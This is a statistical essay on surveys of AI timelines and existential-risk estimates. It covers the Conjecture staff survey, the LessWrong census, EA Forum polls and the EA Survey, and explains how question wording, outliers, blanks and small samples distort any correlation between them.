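Staff at Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, had answered both kinds of question nearly three years earlier, in April 2023. Twenty-three people from across its teams responded, and 22 answered each of the two risk questions (Conjecture, 2023). They estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. They also estimated the probability that AI would cause the same outcomes for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

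| Cause of the catastrophe | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to control AI | 70% | 59% |
| AI for any reason | 80% | 71% |

Nobody gave less than 10% for either question. Both medians are far above the 25% in the Summit survey, even though the Summit question was not limited to AI. But Conjecture set no time limit, and some respondents complained about this. Maris Sala, who ran the survey, suspected that most people had roughly this century in mind. If some were thinking of the next thousand years instead, their risk estimates would be higher for a reason unrelated to their timelines.

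For the date, staff adjusted a curve on the AGI question at Metaculus, a forecasting site, to show how likely they thought each year was. Eighteen people gave usable answers. Their median years ranged from 2027 to 2035, and 2030 and 2035 were the most common. The Metaculus users' own forecast was 2031, which Sala thought had probably influenced the answers. If people with different private views had all moved towards 2031, their dates would be a weaker guide to what they believed.

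The curves also recorded how uncertain each respondent was. The median year by which respondents saw a 75% chance of AGI was 2039, but answers ranged from 2029 to 2300. Two respondents with the same median of 2035 could therefore disagree sharply about whether AGI might take until the next century. Because the range is so wide, any correlation between these 75% years and risk estimates should use ranks.

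Conjecture published results for each question separately but did not report the correlation between dates and risk estimates. The reported counts imply that 17 or 18 staff gave both a date and an answer to either risk question. With 18 people, the 95% interval for a negative correlation would exclude zero only if the correlation were about −0.47 or stronger. A correlation of −0.25, for example, would have an interval from −0.64 to +0.25.

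A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Conjecture internal survey* thought the averages would have been much the same whatever the true danger was. As the commenter remembered it, the company's founder put the chance of doom at about 90% and had started Conjecture specifically to work on alignment under very short timelines. People who join such a company will tend to share both views, which is a good reason not to treat the high averages as independent evidence of danger. The staff may also include few people with late timelines or low risk estimates, which would make any correlation between the two harder to detect.

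### Surveys with only related questions

The Meta Coordination Forum brings together leaders of effective altruism organisations. Before the 2023 event, 41 of 45 people completed a survey about the movement's future, but the published results contain neither AGI dates nor risk estimates. The closest question asked how much the case for building the effective altruism community depends on a significant chance of "long" timelines, meaning AGI after 2040. The answers don't show when respondents themselves expected AGI.

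The forum's organisers also invited 54 AI safety experts, including people at OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, to take a survey, and 19 replied. One question was whether the next one or two years would be so important that the field should work in "sprint mode" and spend its resources quickly. About eight respondents preferred a steadier pace because they expected the field to have as much influence over the next five to ten years.

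Respondents gave several reasons for sprinting besides short timelines. A British summit on AI and a US election were approaching, and some thought that building influence early would help later. Someone could therefore favour a sprint because of the election even if they expected AGI in 2050, and someone who expected it in 2030 could favour a steadier pace because they thought the field was too immature to spend money well.

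Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reported answers from 25 attendees and also included no AGI dates or risk estimates. On average, respondents thought 26.8% of the movement's financial resources should go to work on AI, with individual answers from about 5% to 45%. They also thought the movement should spend about 12% of its money each year, with answers from 5% to 25%.

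A correlation between the preferred spending rate and the preferred share for AI would be hard to interpret as a link between timelines and risk. People who expect AGI soon may want to spend faster, and people who fear it may want to spend more on AI. But the best spending rate also depends on how much money donors are likely to give later, and the best share for AI depends on how much good extra funding would do. The answers may also not be very stable, since attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey and a number of them said they might have answered differently with more time.

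AE Studio's 2024 survey had about 125 alignment researchers, more than twice as many respondents as the Summit survey. A correlation of −0.25 in a sample of that size would have a 95% interval from −0.41 to −0.08, which excludes zero. But on timing, the survey found that respondents generally did not expect AGI within five years. That groups someone who expects AGI in 2030 with someone who expects it in 2080. If most respondents fall into that group, comparing their risk estimates with those of the few who expect AGI sooner would miss most of the disagreement about timelines.

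## Extracting the correlation from LessWrong survey data

The LessWrong census has a much larger sample than any of the polls of safety professionals. For more than a decade, it has included questions about the year of the singularity and the chance of a global catastrophe, and many of the individual answers are online. Nobody seems to have published the correlation between the answers to these two questions. An analyst could compute it in an afternoon, but could easily get the wrong sign, or a coefficient that depends almost entirely on a dozen respondents.

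### The surveys and the public files

Users of the site run the census, and its administrators don't. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started it and organised it most often in the early years. A volunteer who posts as Screwtape has run it since 2022. Turnout has varied enormously:

| 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
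| 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 | about 300 | 61 | 186 | 558 | 279 |

Individual answers are available for at least 2009, 2011 to 2014, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 round was by far the largest, but in the copy Screwtape had, the twelve probability questions have numbers instead of names, so he had to assume that they came in the same order as in earlier years. If that assumption is wrong, an analyst who relies on it might correlate the singularity year with the wrong question, such as belief in God instead of existential risk.

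The public files omit respondents who asked to be left out. In 2013, for example, 1,480 of the 1,636 respondents made their data public. Screwtape also removed the keys that would have let outsiders follow one person from year to year.

Screwtape said the latest survey, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, would stay open until at least 7 January 2026 and promised an analysis later that month, but no results seem to have appeared. He shortened the survey by dropping the previous year's questions about chatbot use, and it is unclear whether he kept both questions needed to calculate the correlation.

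Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* lists correlations between more than 100 pairs of answers, from strongest to weakest. The singularity year appears once, with a correlation of 0.131 with belief in the supernatural. The catastrophe question appears seven times, but never with the singularity year. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.096. If Alexander tested every pair and listed all those at least that strong, the missing correlation was between about −0.1 and +0.1. But he didn't say he had done this, and a few respondents who gave extremely late years could have hidden a real link.

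LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists results and follow-up analyses up to early 2025. They cover subjects such as donations, cryonics and whether people's ethical theories affect their behaviour, and none has a title about timelines and risk.

### The questions that can be paired

The 2023 round is the best place to start because it had 558 respondents and two questions about dates. The first was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI (usually AI that improves itself) transforms the world faster than humans can follow. People disagree about what would count, and some would place it years after AGI.

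The second asked when AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". This is closer to AGI, although it leaves out manual work. A LessWrong user had suggested a similar question when Screwtape was collecting ideas for the census, because he thought more people would state a timeline for it than for "the singularity". His version asked about *all* the tasks of expert knowledge workers. The published question left out "all", so a respondent could reasonably answer that AI was already doing some of them. Thirty-one of the 425 respondents gave 2023 or an earlier year, and some of them argued that GPT models had already reached the milestone.

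The median predicted year was 2040 for the singularity and 2030 for expert intellectual work. An analyst should correlate respondents' answers to each question with their risk estimates separately, because the average of a respondent's two years would not be a prediction for either event.

### Which way the risk question points

The results list the catastrophe question as "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", with a median answer of 65. Anyone going only by the label would conclude that the typical LessWrong reader thought a global catastrophe more likely than not.

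Respondents gave the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, so a median of 65 means a 35% risk. Screwtape acknowledged in the 2023 results that the question's heading did not match its description.

He reversed the question for 2024, when it asked for the probability that humanity would *not* make it to 2100 without such a catastrophe. The median was 30. If the 65 had meant risk, LessWrong readers would have halved their estimate in a year. Read as survival, the 2023 answers fit the new ones well:

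| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, subtracted from 100 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 42.4% |
| 2024, as answered | 10% | 30% | 65% | 38.7% |

The reversal may also explain a 2014 result that Alexander found odd. Belief in global catastrophic risk correlated negatively with most of the views popular on LessWrong, including agreement with MIRI's mission (−0.174). By 2014, MIRI's work focused on the dangers of advanced AI, so one would expect its supporters to see more risk. If the 2014 question also asked about survival, the negative correlation means that they did, and the result looked odd only because the variable was mislabeled.

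An analyst should subtract each 2023 answer from 100 to turn it into a risk estimate, assuming respondents understood the question. The subtraction reverses the sign of the correlation with timelines but doesn't change its strength. Someone who skips this step and finds a correlation of +0.20 might conclude that people who expect AI later are more worried, when they are in fact less worried.

Respondents who answered the label instead of the question are harder to deal with. Suppose a person believes that the risk is 10% and writes 10. After the subtraction, they appear to believe that it is 90%. If a share $m$ of respondents made this mistake, and they were otherwise like everyone else, the correlation would shrink to roughly

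$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx (1-2m)\,r_{\text{true}}.$$

A true correlation of −0.25 would weaken to about −0.20 if one respondent in ten misread the question and to −0.15 if one in five did. If half did, it would disappear.

If opinions had not changed since 2023 and everyone understood the 2024 wording, a misreading rate of about 16% in 2023 would explain the difference between the two averages in the table. But because of chance variation, the rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40%. The new wording may also have confused people, since it contained two negatives and one respondent asked for a version without any.

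Another question from 2023 could help identify individual respondents who misread the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that claims about the imminent end of the world are always exaggerated. Someone who strongly agreed but apparently gave humanity a 5% chance of reaching 2100 probably misread something. An analyst could compute the correlation with and without such respondents, as long as they choose whom to exclude before looking at anyone's timeline.

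Format errors are a similar problem. The instructions asked for percentages, so if a respondent who meant 65% wrote 0.65 instead of 65, subtracting it from 100 turns a fairly optimistic answer into a 99.35% risk of catastrophe. In 2023, eight people said they hadn't read the instructions and would use the wrong format, though one of them used the right one. People who made the mistake without noticing are harder to find than the other seven.

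Answers to other questions can help identify respondents who wrote probabilities as fractions instead of percentages. The median probability for man-made global warming was 96, so somebody who wrote 0.96 there was probably using fractions throughout. In 2024, Screwtape added a test question on the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Of 261 people, 255 answered 50 and four answered 0.5.

Other answers were impossible or jokes. The global warming answers in 2023 had an average of 90.9 and a standard deviation of 44.9, which can't happen if every answer lies between 0 and 100, so at least one person must have entered a much larger number. Screwtape also asked for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Two people put it at essentially 100% and another at 69.42%, so their other answers are worth checking. The final question asked whether respondents had answered honestly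 and accurately, but it can't be used to filter out bad answers because all 509 people who answered it said yes.

### A catastrophe from any cause

The census question covers every cause, like the question in the 2026 Summit survey, but it defines the outcome differently. A plague that killed 95% of people would count even if the survivors rebuilt civilisation, while an AI takeover that left most people alive but permanently powerless would not. So the answers are at best an approximate measure of existential risk from AI.

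Two older rounds show what respondents had in mind at the time. In 2013 and 2014, they also chose the likeliest cause of a global catastrophe:

| Likeliest cause | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 23% | 21% |
| Unfriendly AI | 14% | 16% |
| Nuclear war | 13% | 16% |
| Environmental collapse | 15% | 15% |
| Economic or political collapse | 11% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 9% | 8% |
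| Asteroid strike | 4% | 4% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 3% |

In 2014, only about one respondent in six chose "unfriendly AI", a common name on the forum for AI with goals that conflict with human interests. The share would probably be higher now, after a decade of rapid progress in AI, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 results include this question.

Risks that have nothing to do with AI weaken the correlation, because they add differences between respondents that timelines cannot explain. If those other risks are unrelated to timelines, and total risk is roughly the sum of the two parts, then

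$$r_{\text{all causes}} \approx r_{\text{AI}} \times \frac{s_{\text{AI}}}{s_{\text{all causes}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the respondents' estimates. Suppose that estimates of AI risk have a correlation of −0.25 with timelines. If respondents disagree just as much about other risks as about AI, and the two disagreements are independent, the all-cause correlation is about −0.18. It falls to about −0.11 if they disagree twice as much about the other risks.

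Other risks may also be related to timelines. Someone who expects a nuclear war in the 2030s has reason to expect a late singularity, since a ruined civilisation would not be building advanced AI. That person would give a late date and a high risk estimate. Enough people like this could make the overall correlation close to zero or even positive, even if everyone who feared AI expected it soon.

The 2014 data allow a partial check. The 244 people who chose unfriendly AI probably had it in mind when they answered the catastrophe question. If they gave singularity years at the same rate as other respondents, about 190 of them answered both questions, enough to distinguish a correlation of about 0.14 from zero. An analyst could also compare their singularity years with those of people who chose other causes. If the first group gave earlier years, that would suggest that people who expect AI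 soon are more likely to rank it above other dangers, though someone could rank it first and still put the total risk at only 2%.

### Years in the distant past and the far future

The raw singularity answers from 2023 have a standard deviation of 226 years. Screwtape reported the results before and after two rounds of trimming:

| Answers included | Respondents | Average | Standard deviation | Median |
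|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 397 | 2050.8 | 226.4 | 2040 |
| Without years in the past | 391 | 2071.3 | 106.2 | 2040 |
| Also without 2500 or later | 383 | 2058.6 | 52.2 | 2040 |

The averages and sample sizes imply that the six answers he removed in the first round of trimming averaged roughly 715 AD, and the eight he removed in the second averaged about 2680. With or without these answers, the median was 2040 and the middle half ran from 2033 to 2060.

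These 14 people are less than 4% of the sample but account for about 95% of the variance in the raw years, so they can dominate an ordinary correlation. If the other 383 had a correlation of −0.25 and the 14 all gave exactly the average risk estimate, the correlation across the full sample would shrink to about −0.06. If the 14 gave extreme risk estimates instead, they could create a strong correlation in either direction.

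The median answer in 2024 was again 2040, but the raw average was about 2677 and the standard deviation about 7,055 years. A single answer near the year 100,000 could have produced almost all of that spread. After Screwtape removed eight answers that were in the past or later than 3000, the standard deviation fell to 68 years.

Trimming alone is unsatisfactory because the result can depend on the cutoff. Screwtape called his 2023 cutoff at 2500 "super arbitrary" and warned that a different one would have given a different average. In 2024, he kept a cluster of answers at exactly 2500 that he would have removed under the previous year's rule. An analyst who tried several cutoffs and reported only the one with the most interesting correlation could mislead readers.

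A rank correlation avoids most of this problem, because the years 2500 and 100,000 both rank near the end. Ranks are useful even after trimming, because the remaining dates are still lopsided, with the lower quartile seven years before the median and the upper quartile 20 years after it.

Answers that give a year in the past need separate treatment, because ranking would count someone who answered 715 as expecting the singularity sooner than anyone who gave a future year. Such an answer may be a joke, or the respondent may have typed "30" to mean 30 years from now. An analyst can exclude these answers or, when the intended year is obvious, correct them.

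For expert intellectual work, an answer of 2022 might be sincere. The analyst could reasonably treat all answers up to 2023 as "already happened" and give them the same rank, since it hardly matters whether someone thinks a 2020 model or a 2023 model could first do this work. But respondents who gave these answers might have thought the question meant some expert tasks rather than all of them, so the analyst should also compute the correlation without them. Removing them barely changed the median or the spread, but the correlation could still change noticeably.

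### Blank answers and people who expect no singularity

Of the 558 respondents in 2023, 493 answered the catastrophe question and 397 gave a singularity year. The results don't include how many did both, but the number must be between 332 and 397. The minimum is 493 + 397 − 558 = 332, which assumes that everyone who skipped one question answered the other. For the question about expert intellectual work, the range is 360 to 425. The public file will contain somewhat fewer of these respondents.

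With 332 people, a correlation of −0.25 would have a 95% interval from about −0.35 to −0.15, while the Summit survey's interval for the same coefficient ran from −0.48 to just above zero. The method is only approximate for rank correlations, which usually have slightly wider intervals. LessWrong respondents' dates also vary much more, with the middle half spanning 27 years compared with five at the Summit, and this wider spread should make a real link easier to see.

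The 161 people who gave no singularity year could bias the correlation if they differ from the rest. The census's instructions on when to leave this question blank have varied between years, so a blank may come from someone who thinks the singularity will never happen, someone who finds the concept meaningless, or someone who got bored and stopped. The first is effectively a very late timeline, but ordinary statistical software will drop it without warning.

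If people who don't expect a singularity also see little danger from AI, leaving them out will weaken the correlation. But some may have left the question blank because they expect civilisation to collapse first. They would have high risk estimates, so leaving them out would make the correlation look more negative than it is.

The neighbouring question on expert intellectual work can help separate these cases. Someone who answered it but left the singularity question blank was still working through the survey, so they probably skipped that question on purpose. If they also expected AI to match experts by 2030, they may accept short AI timelines and reject only the idea of a singularity, so it would be a mistake to count them as "never".

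The analyst could then compute the rank correlation twice, first without the blanks and then with the blanks that seem deliberate tied for last place. The second calculation is possible because ranking can place "never" after every year without assigning it a number. If the two results are close, the blanks don't matter much. If they differ widely, the correlation is best reported as the range between them.

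The blanks also affect the median, because the published figure covers only people who named a year. At least 96 people answered the catastrophe question but gave no singularity year. If exactly 96 did so and all of them meant "never", the median timeline among people who answered the catastrophe question would move from 2040 to somewhere between 2040 and 2060.

### What the published results add up to

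In 2024, respondents also said whether they considered themselves members of several communities. For AI alignment, 62 said yes, 75 said "sorta" and 123 said no. Since everyone was asked the same questions, comparing these groups would directly test whether the correlation is stronger among people involved in alignment. But the groups are small. Even if all 62 members and 123 non-members had given both a year and a risk estimate, the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.3 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

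The medians have moved in the expected direction. Between 2014 and 2023, the median singularity year fell from 2090 to 2040, and the median risk rose from 20% to 35% if the 2014 question also asked about survival. This is weak evidence for a link between individuals' answers, because many of the respondents had changed. The risk also covers every cause, so it could have risen because people became more worried about pandemics or war. The 2100 deadline was also nine years closer, which by itself should have slightly lowered the risk.

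The table shows three of the rounds that have published medians for both a date and a risk. The 2014 risk figure assumes the survival wording. The sixth column gives the smallest and largest possible numbers of people who answered both questions.

| Year | Respondents | Date question | Median year | Median risk of catastrophe by 2100, all causes | Answered both | Published correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
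| 2014 | 1,503 | Singularity | 2090 | 20% | 1,068–1,177 | None |
| 2023 | 558 | Singularity | 2040 | 35% | 332–397 | None |
| 2023 | 558 | Expert intellectual work | 2030 | 35% | 360–425 | None |
| 2024 | 279 | Singularity | 2040 | 30% | 158–201 | None |

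## Reading forum polls and effective altruism surveys

LessWrong readers and effective altruists also run informal polls on their forums. In one from late 2022, participants who expected AGI early also tended to fear an AI takeover, but the poll has no correlation coefficient. A LessWrong user ran it on Pol.is, a website where participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The announcement, *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, said that anyone could add a statement and that the software would group people by how similarly they voted.

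After about a month, 74 people had cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. The software had put 70 of them into two groups, whose main disagreements appear in *Poll Results on AGI*:

| Statement | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2040 is more likely than not | 90% agreed | Mostly disagreed |
| A human-level "AI scientist" could improve itself to superhuman levels | 90% agreed | 33% agreed |
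| The chance of an AI takeover is above 15% | 79% agreed | 60% disagreed |
| By 2035, AGI will need less computing power than PaLM, a 2022 Google language model | Mostly agreed or passed | 71% disagreed |

The third row reverses the statement that people voted on, which was that the chance of a takeover is *below* 15%. Members of group A therefore expressed their higher risk estimates by disagreeing with that statement.

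### How software groups voters

Analysts usually turn each person's votes into numbers, such as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. A simple program starts with two provisional groups and calculates each group's average vote on every statement. It moves anyone whose votes are closer to the other group's averages, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nobody moves. It can do the same with three, four or five groups and keep the number that separates people most clearly.

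New votes can change both who belongs to a group and how many groups there are. The LessWrong poll briefly had five groups. For a while it also had a stable third group of people who expected AGI soon but didn't think it would be very dangerous. That group later disappeared, probably because the software moved its members into whichever of the two remaining groups voted most like them, not because they changed their minds.

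Grouping is a good way to find views that people hold together. In group A, these views were early AGI, AI that improves itself to superhuman levels, and a substantial chance of a takeover. In this group, 10% did not agree with the first statement in the table and 21% did not agree with the third, so if the same people voted on both, at least 69% agreed with both.

The large gap on self-improvement suggests that a shared premise about AI's capabilities may connect early dates with fear of a takeover. Deference may also link the two. *Deference on AI Timelines Survey Results* reports whom 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said, in October 2022, they deferred to most on AI timelines. Someone who takes their AGI date from a prominent forecaster might well take their risk estimate from the same person.

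### Why the groups don't give a correlation

Two groups can differ sharply on a pair of statements even when the answers to those statements are unrelated. For example, suppose eight voters respond to three statements, with one voter for each possible combination of yes and no. The four who said yes at least twice form one group, and the other four form a second. Every voter is closer to the average of their own group than to that of the other, so grouping software could produce this division. In the first group, 75% said yes to each statement, compared with 25% in the second, but the correlation between any two statements across all eight voters is zero.

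The gap on AGI before 2040 in the real poll was probably larger than this, which makes a complete illusion less likely. Even so, the published percentages are compatible with very different correlations. Suppose that each group had 100 people, that 10% of group B agreed about 2040, and that nobody passed. The number of people who held both views could then be anywhere between these extremes:

| | Early AGI, higher risk | Early AGI, lower risk | Late AGI, higher risk | Late AGI, lower risk | Correlation |
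|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 69 | 31 | 50 | 50 | +0.19 |
| Largest overlap | 89 | 11 | 30 | 70 | +0.60 |

The expected sign is positive here because the statement is about AGI by a fixed date. If 30% of group B had agreed with the statement about 2040, instead of 10%, the range would widen to between −0.05 and +0.78.

With the individual votes, an analyst could count the people in each of the four combinations and calculate the correlation directly. But the average participant voted on only about 28 of the 55 statements, so many people would be missing from the count. If participants had picked statements at random, about 20 of the 74 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair, though the best-known statements probably attracted more votes.

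Even a complete set of votes would show only which side of 2040 and of 15% each person was on, losing detail as the Summit survey's split at 2032 does. The poll is therefore decent evidence that many LessWrong readers held both views in 2022, but it can't show whether the views were more strongly linked among them than among safety professionals or machine learning researchers.

### Dates from the Effective Altruism Forum

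Towards the end of 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum ran several polls that come closer to providing pairs of dates and risk estimates. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, voters gave the year by which they saw an even chance of each of three events:

| Event | Median year |
|---|---|
| AI can do the intellectual tasks of human experts (called AGI in the results) | 2035 |
| The singularity | 2038.5 |
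| The world gets "crazy" | 2035 |

The first two questions used wording from the 2023 LessWrong census, where the medians were 2030 and 2040. The organiser suspected that effective altruists who work on AI were more likely to vote and also expected AGI sooner. If so, the poll's medians are too early for the movement as a whole.

Voters could define "crazy" as they wished. The organiser's suggestions included unemployment above 20% in most countries, widespread political unrest and economic growth of more than 10% a year. A voter could expect 2030 to be crazy because they think AI will make everyone rich, so the answer is another kind of timeline and is weak evidence of how much danger they see.

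The scale had 21 positions, running from 2026 to 2300 in increasingly large steps and ending with "later" and "never". Someone who expected AGI in 2033 had to choose between 2032 and 2035. The singularity median of 2038.5 is the midpoint between two neighbouring positions, 2037 and 2040. A rank correlation suits these answers, and the "never" option avoids the ambiguity that blank answers create on the LessWrong census.

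The percentage in the forum's vote labels shows how far a vote is from the middle of the scale towards one end. An analyst copying the answers could misread it as a probability. For example, the forum's software labelled one vote for 2029 "70% 2026", which looks like a 70% chance of something happening in 2026. The middle of the scale is the eleventh position, 2050, and 2026 is ten steps away. The vote is seven of those steps from the middle, at the fourth position, which is 2029.

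### Matching answers by name

Other users can see who cast each vote, so they can match one person's answers across polls. The organiser did this for the polls on when AGI would arrive and when the world would get "crazy". Judging by the medians, voters expected "crazy" about one year after AGI (the organiser estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale). But the gap was about three years when the organiser compared each person's two dates.

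Three invented voters show how this can happen:

| Voter | AGI | "Crazy" | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2030 | 2033 | +3 |
| K | 2034 | 2037 | +3 |
| L | 2040 | 2035 | −5 |
| Median | 2034 | 2035 | +3 |

The medians are one year apart, although no voter gave dates one year apart. The median date for AGI is K's and the median date for "crazy" is L's, so the one-year gap is between two different people's answers.

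The same organiser also ran *Quick Polls on AGI Doom*, so an analyst could try matching voters' AGI dates with their risk estimates. Unfortunately, very few people answered the risk questions:

| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest outcome that counts as doom | 21 | About 80% did not count disempowerment |
| Probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, given AGI | 12 | Median 15% |
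| Probability of disempowerment without mass loss of life, given AGI | 5–7 | Median 15% |
| Overall P(doom), given AGI | 5–7 | Median 15% |
| Lowest P(doom) that makes developing AGI unacceptable | 5–7 | Median 1% |

One commenter counted 25 question marks in the poll and thought a proper response would take many hours. That may help explain why only about a third of the people who answered the first question reached the last. After several days, the organiser also advertised the polls on LessWrong and saw a few responses soon afterwards, so some voters were probably not regular users of the Effective Altruism Forum.

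The organiser did not publish a correlation between AGI dates and probabilities of mass loss of life. At most 12 people could have given both, and the number may well be lower, so readers could learn almost nothing from such a correlation. If all 12 did and the correlation was −0.25, its 95% interval would run from −0.72 to +0.38. With six people, the interval would run from −0.88 to +0.70, and the correlation would have to be about −0.81 or stronger for the interval to exclude zero.

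Matching respondents across the two polls also changes whose views the analyst is studying. If 40 people gave dates, 12 gave risk estimates and eight did both, the correlation would describe only those eight, who may be unusually interested in AI. The polls' medians would describe the 40 and the 12, so readers could easily assume that the correlation covers more than eight people.

People with unusual views can also be missing from the data because of those views. One commenter on the timeline polls put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at far less than 0.01%, but didn't know how to choose a median year, and illustrated this with a random number generator that gave 2158 and then 2083. If people like this skip the question, the data will lack some of the longest timelines, making range restriction (the weakening of a correlation when answers cover only a narrow range) more likely.

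Differing definitions of doom are another obstacle. Voters chose the mildest outcome they would still call doom from eleven scenarios, which ranged from a suffering catastrophe to rising welfare for everyone with much greater inequality. Most did not count a bloodless loss of control to AI as doom, whereas the 2026 Summit survey explicitly included permanent human disempowerment in its risk question. One commenter gave disempowerment a probability of 60% and mass loss of life a much lower one, so this person's P(doom) is at least 60% if disempowerment counts as doom and well below 60% if only mass loss of life does.

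Another commenter considered the middle scenarios unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way of those in power end up dead. Someone who believes this expects nearly all disempowerment to lead to extinction, so their risk estimate barely depends on which definition they use. An analyst who wants comparable risk estimates would do better to use the separate questions about mass loss of life and disempowerment than the overall P(doom), even though few people answered them.

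### What the Effective Altruism Survey asks

Rethink Priorities' Effective Altruism Survey has far more respondents. A forum page called *Effective Altruism Survey* lists reports on its rounds since 2014, and none has a title about AI timelines or the probability of an AI catastrophe. The closest is a report from the 2023 supplement on "time preferences for impact", or when people want to do good.

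The survey has often included AI risk, but as a cause that competes with others for money and attention. Respondents have rated causes since 2015, most recently on a scale from 1 (no resources) to 5 (the top priority). In the 2020 round, the wording of the AI item was "Reducing risks from artificial intelligence", as Moss and Schmiess reported. None of these answers is a probability:

| Round | What respondents gave | Respondents | Result for AI risk |
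|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Priority rating | Not stated | Among the five highest-rated causes |
| 2022 | Priority rating | About 3,000 | One of the two highest-rated causes |
| 2023 supplement | Ideal share of resources | About 600 in the whole survey | Average of 23.2% |
| 2024 | Priority rating | About 1,850 | Top priority for 35%, near-top or top for about 70% |

The 2019 result comes from *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Elsey and Moss (2024) report the results for 2022 and the supplement in *EA Survey*, and Pedersen and Moss (2025) report those for 2024 in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*.

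Like the Summit survey's questions about resources, a priority rating is a poor substitute for a risk estimate, because it depends partly on respondents' ethics, how much good they think extra work would do, and how willing they are to support work that will probably fail. In 2022, 66% agreed that they were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact. Elsey and Moss found that these respondents tended to give AI risk a higher priority, as did people who thought the very long-term future matters most. Someone who holds both views could make AI their top priority while putting the risk at 1%.

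Expecting AGI soon could raise or lower a person's priority rating for AI safety. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 might want to put all available money into AI safety immediately, or might think it is too late for new projects to make a difference. So even if the survey had recorded when respondents expected AGI, correlating those dates with the priority ratings would not show whether people who expect AGI sooner also see more danger.

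One commenter on the 2024 results asked whether AI risk was really a "longtermist" cause, meaning one supported mainly for the sake of the far future, since many effective altruists seemed to think AI could be dangerous within ten years. David Moss, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents who gave AI a higher priority also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the longtermist category and less to near-term causes. But that category's label included global catastrophic risks, so a respondent who expected AGI in 2030 and worried only about people alive today could have chosen it too. Readers therefore can't infer respondents' timelines from these allocations.

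Nobody seems to have published a cross-tabulation of AI timelines and AI risk estimates from any round of the survey. The published reports relate the AI ratings to age, gender, engagement with the movement and agreement with philosophical claims, including the claim that ants are likely to feel pain.

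## Separating a real link from one created by wording and reporting

A poll can show a negative correlation between timelines and risk estimates even if no respondent thinks early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI. The wording of the risk question alone can produce this correlation, and so can respondents' reluctance to sound alarmist. Other distortions can hide a real link.

### Deadlines

Many risk questions stop at 2100. If a respondent thinks that only AGI could cause the catastrophe, their answer should be

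$$P(\text{catastrophe by 2100}) = P(\text{AGI by 2100}) \times P(\text{catastrophe by 2100} \mid \text{AGI by 2100}).$$

The last term is the conditional risk. Suppose three people all put it at 35% and disagree only about when AGI will arrive:

| Chance of AGI by 2100 | Conditional risk | Reported risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 35% | 34% |
| 85% | 35% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 17.5% |

The third person's timeline is 2100 by definition. If the other two gave 2035 and 2055, the correlation between dates and reported risks would be almost exactly −1, even though all three consider AGI equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

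Real respondents also disagree about the conditional risk, which dilutes the effect. If that disagreement is unrelated to their timelines, the correlation between the chance of AGI by 2100 and the reported risk is

$$r = \frac{\bar{c}\,s_a}{\sqrt{\bar{a}^2 s_c^2 + \bar{c}^2 s_a^2 + s_a^2 s_c^2}}$$

where $a$ is a respondent's chance of AGI by 2100, $c$ is their conditional risk, a bar marks an average and $s$ is a standard deviation. Suppose that conditional risks average 35% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. In a group where the chance of AGI by 2100 averages 95%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the deadline creates a correlation of only 0.06. If the chance averages 70% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation is 0.43. (With timelines in years, the sign would be negative and the size slightly different.)

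A deadline in the risk question matters most in groups where many people doubt that AGI will arrive this century. It could make the link between timelines and risk estimates look stronger among machine learning researchers in general than in the safety community, even if neither group thought that AGI's arrival date affects the danger.

In the 2026 Summit survey, the 2100 deadline probably had a small effect, because everyone gave AGI at least an even chance by 2045. Suppose that the person who said 2045 gave a 90% chance by 2100 and the person who said 2027 gave 99%. If both gave a conditional risk of 35%, the deadline would lower the later person's answer by about three points more than the earlier person's. Spread over the 18 years between their forecasts, that is less than 0.2 points a year. The rough slope for that survey was 1.5 points a year, so the deadline would explain only about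 an eighth of it.

The 11 forecasters in the group Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2100 at 81%, and the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by then at 25%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a takeover risk of about 31% if transformative AI arrives by 2100.

Individual estimates of the chance of transformative AI ranged from 45% to 99.5%. If every forecaster had accepted the 31% chance of takeover given transformative AI, their takeover estimates would have ranged from about 14% to 31%. They actually ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so most of the spread must come from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. As a group, the five of the 11 forecasters who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined gave transformative AI a slightly higher chance, 86%,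 but put takeover at only 14%. If the deadline alone explained the difference, their takeover estimate would have been higher too.

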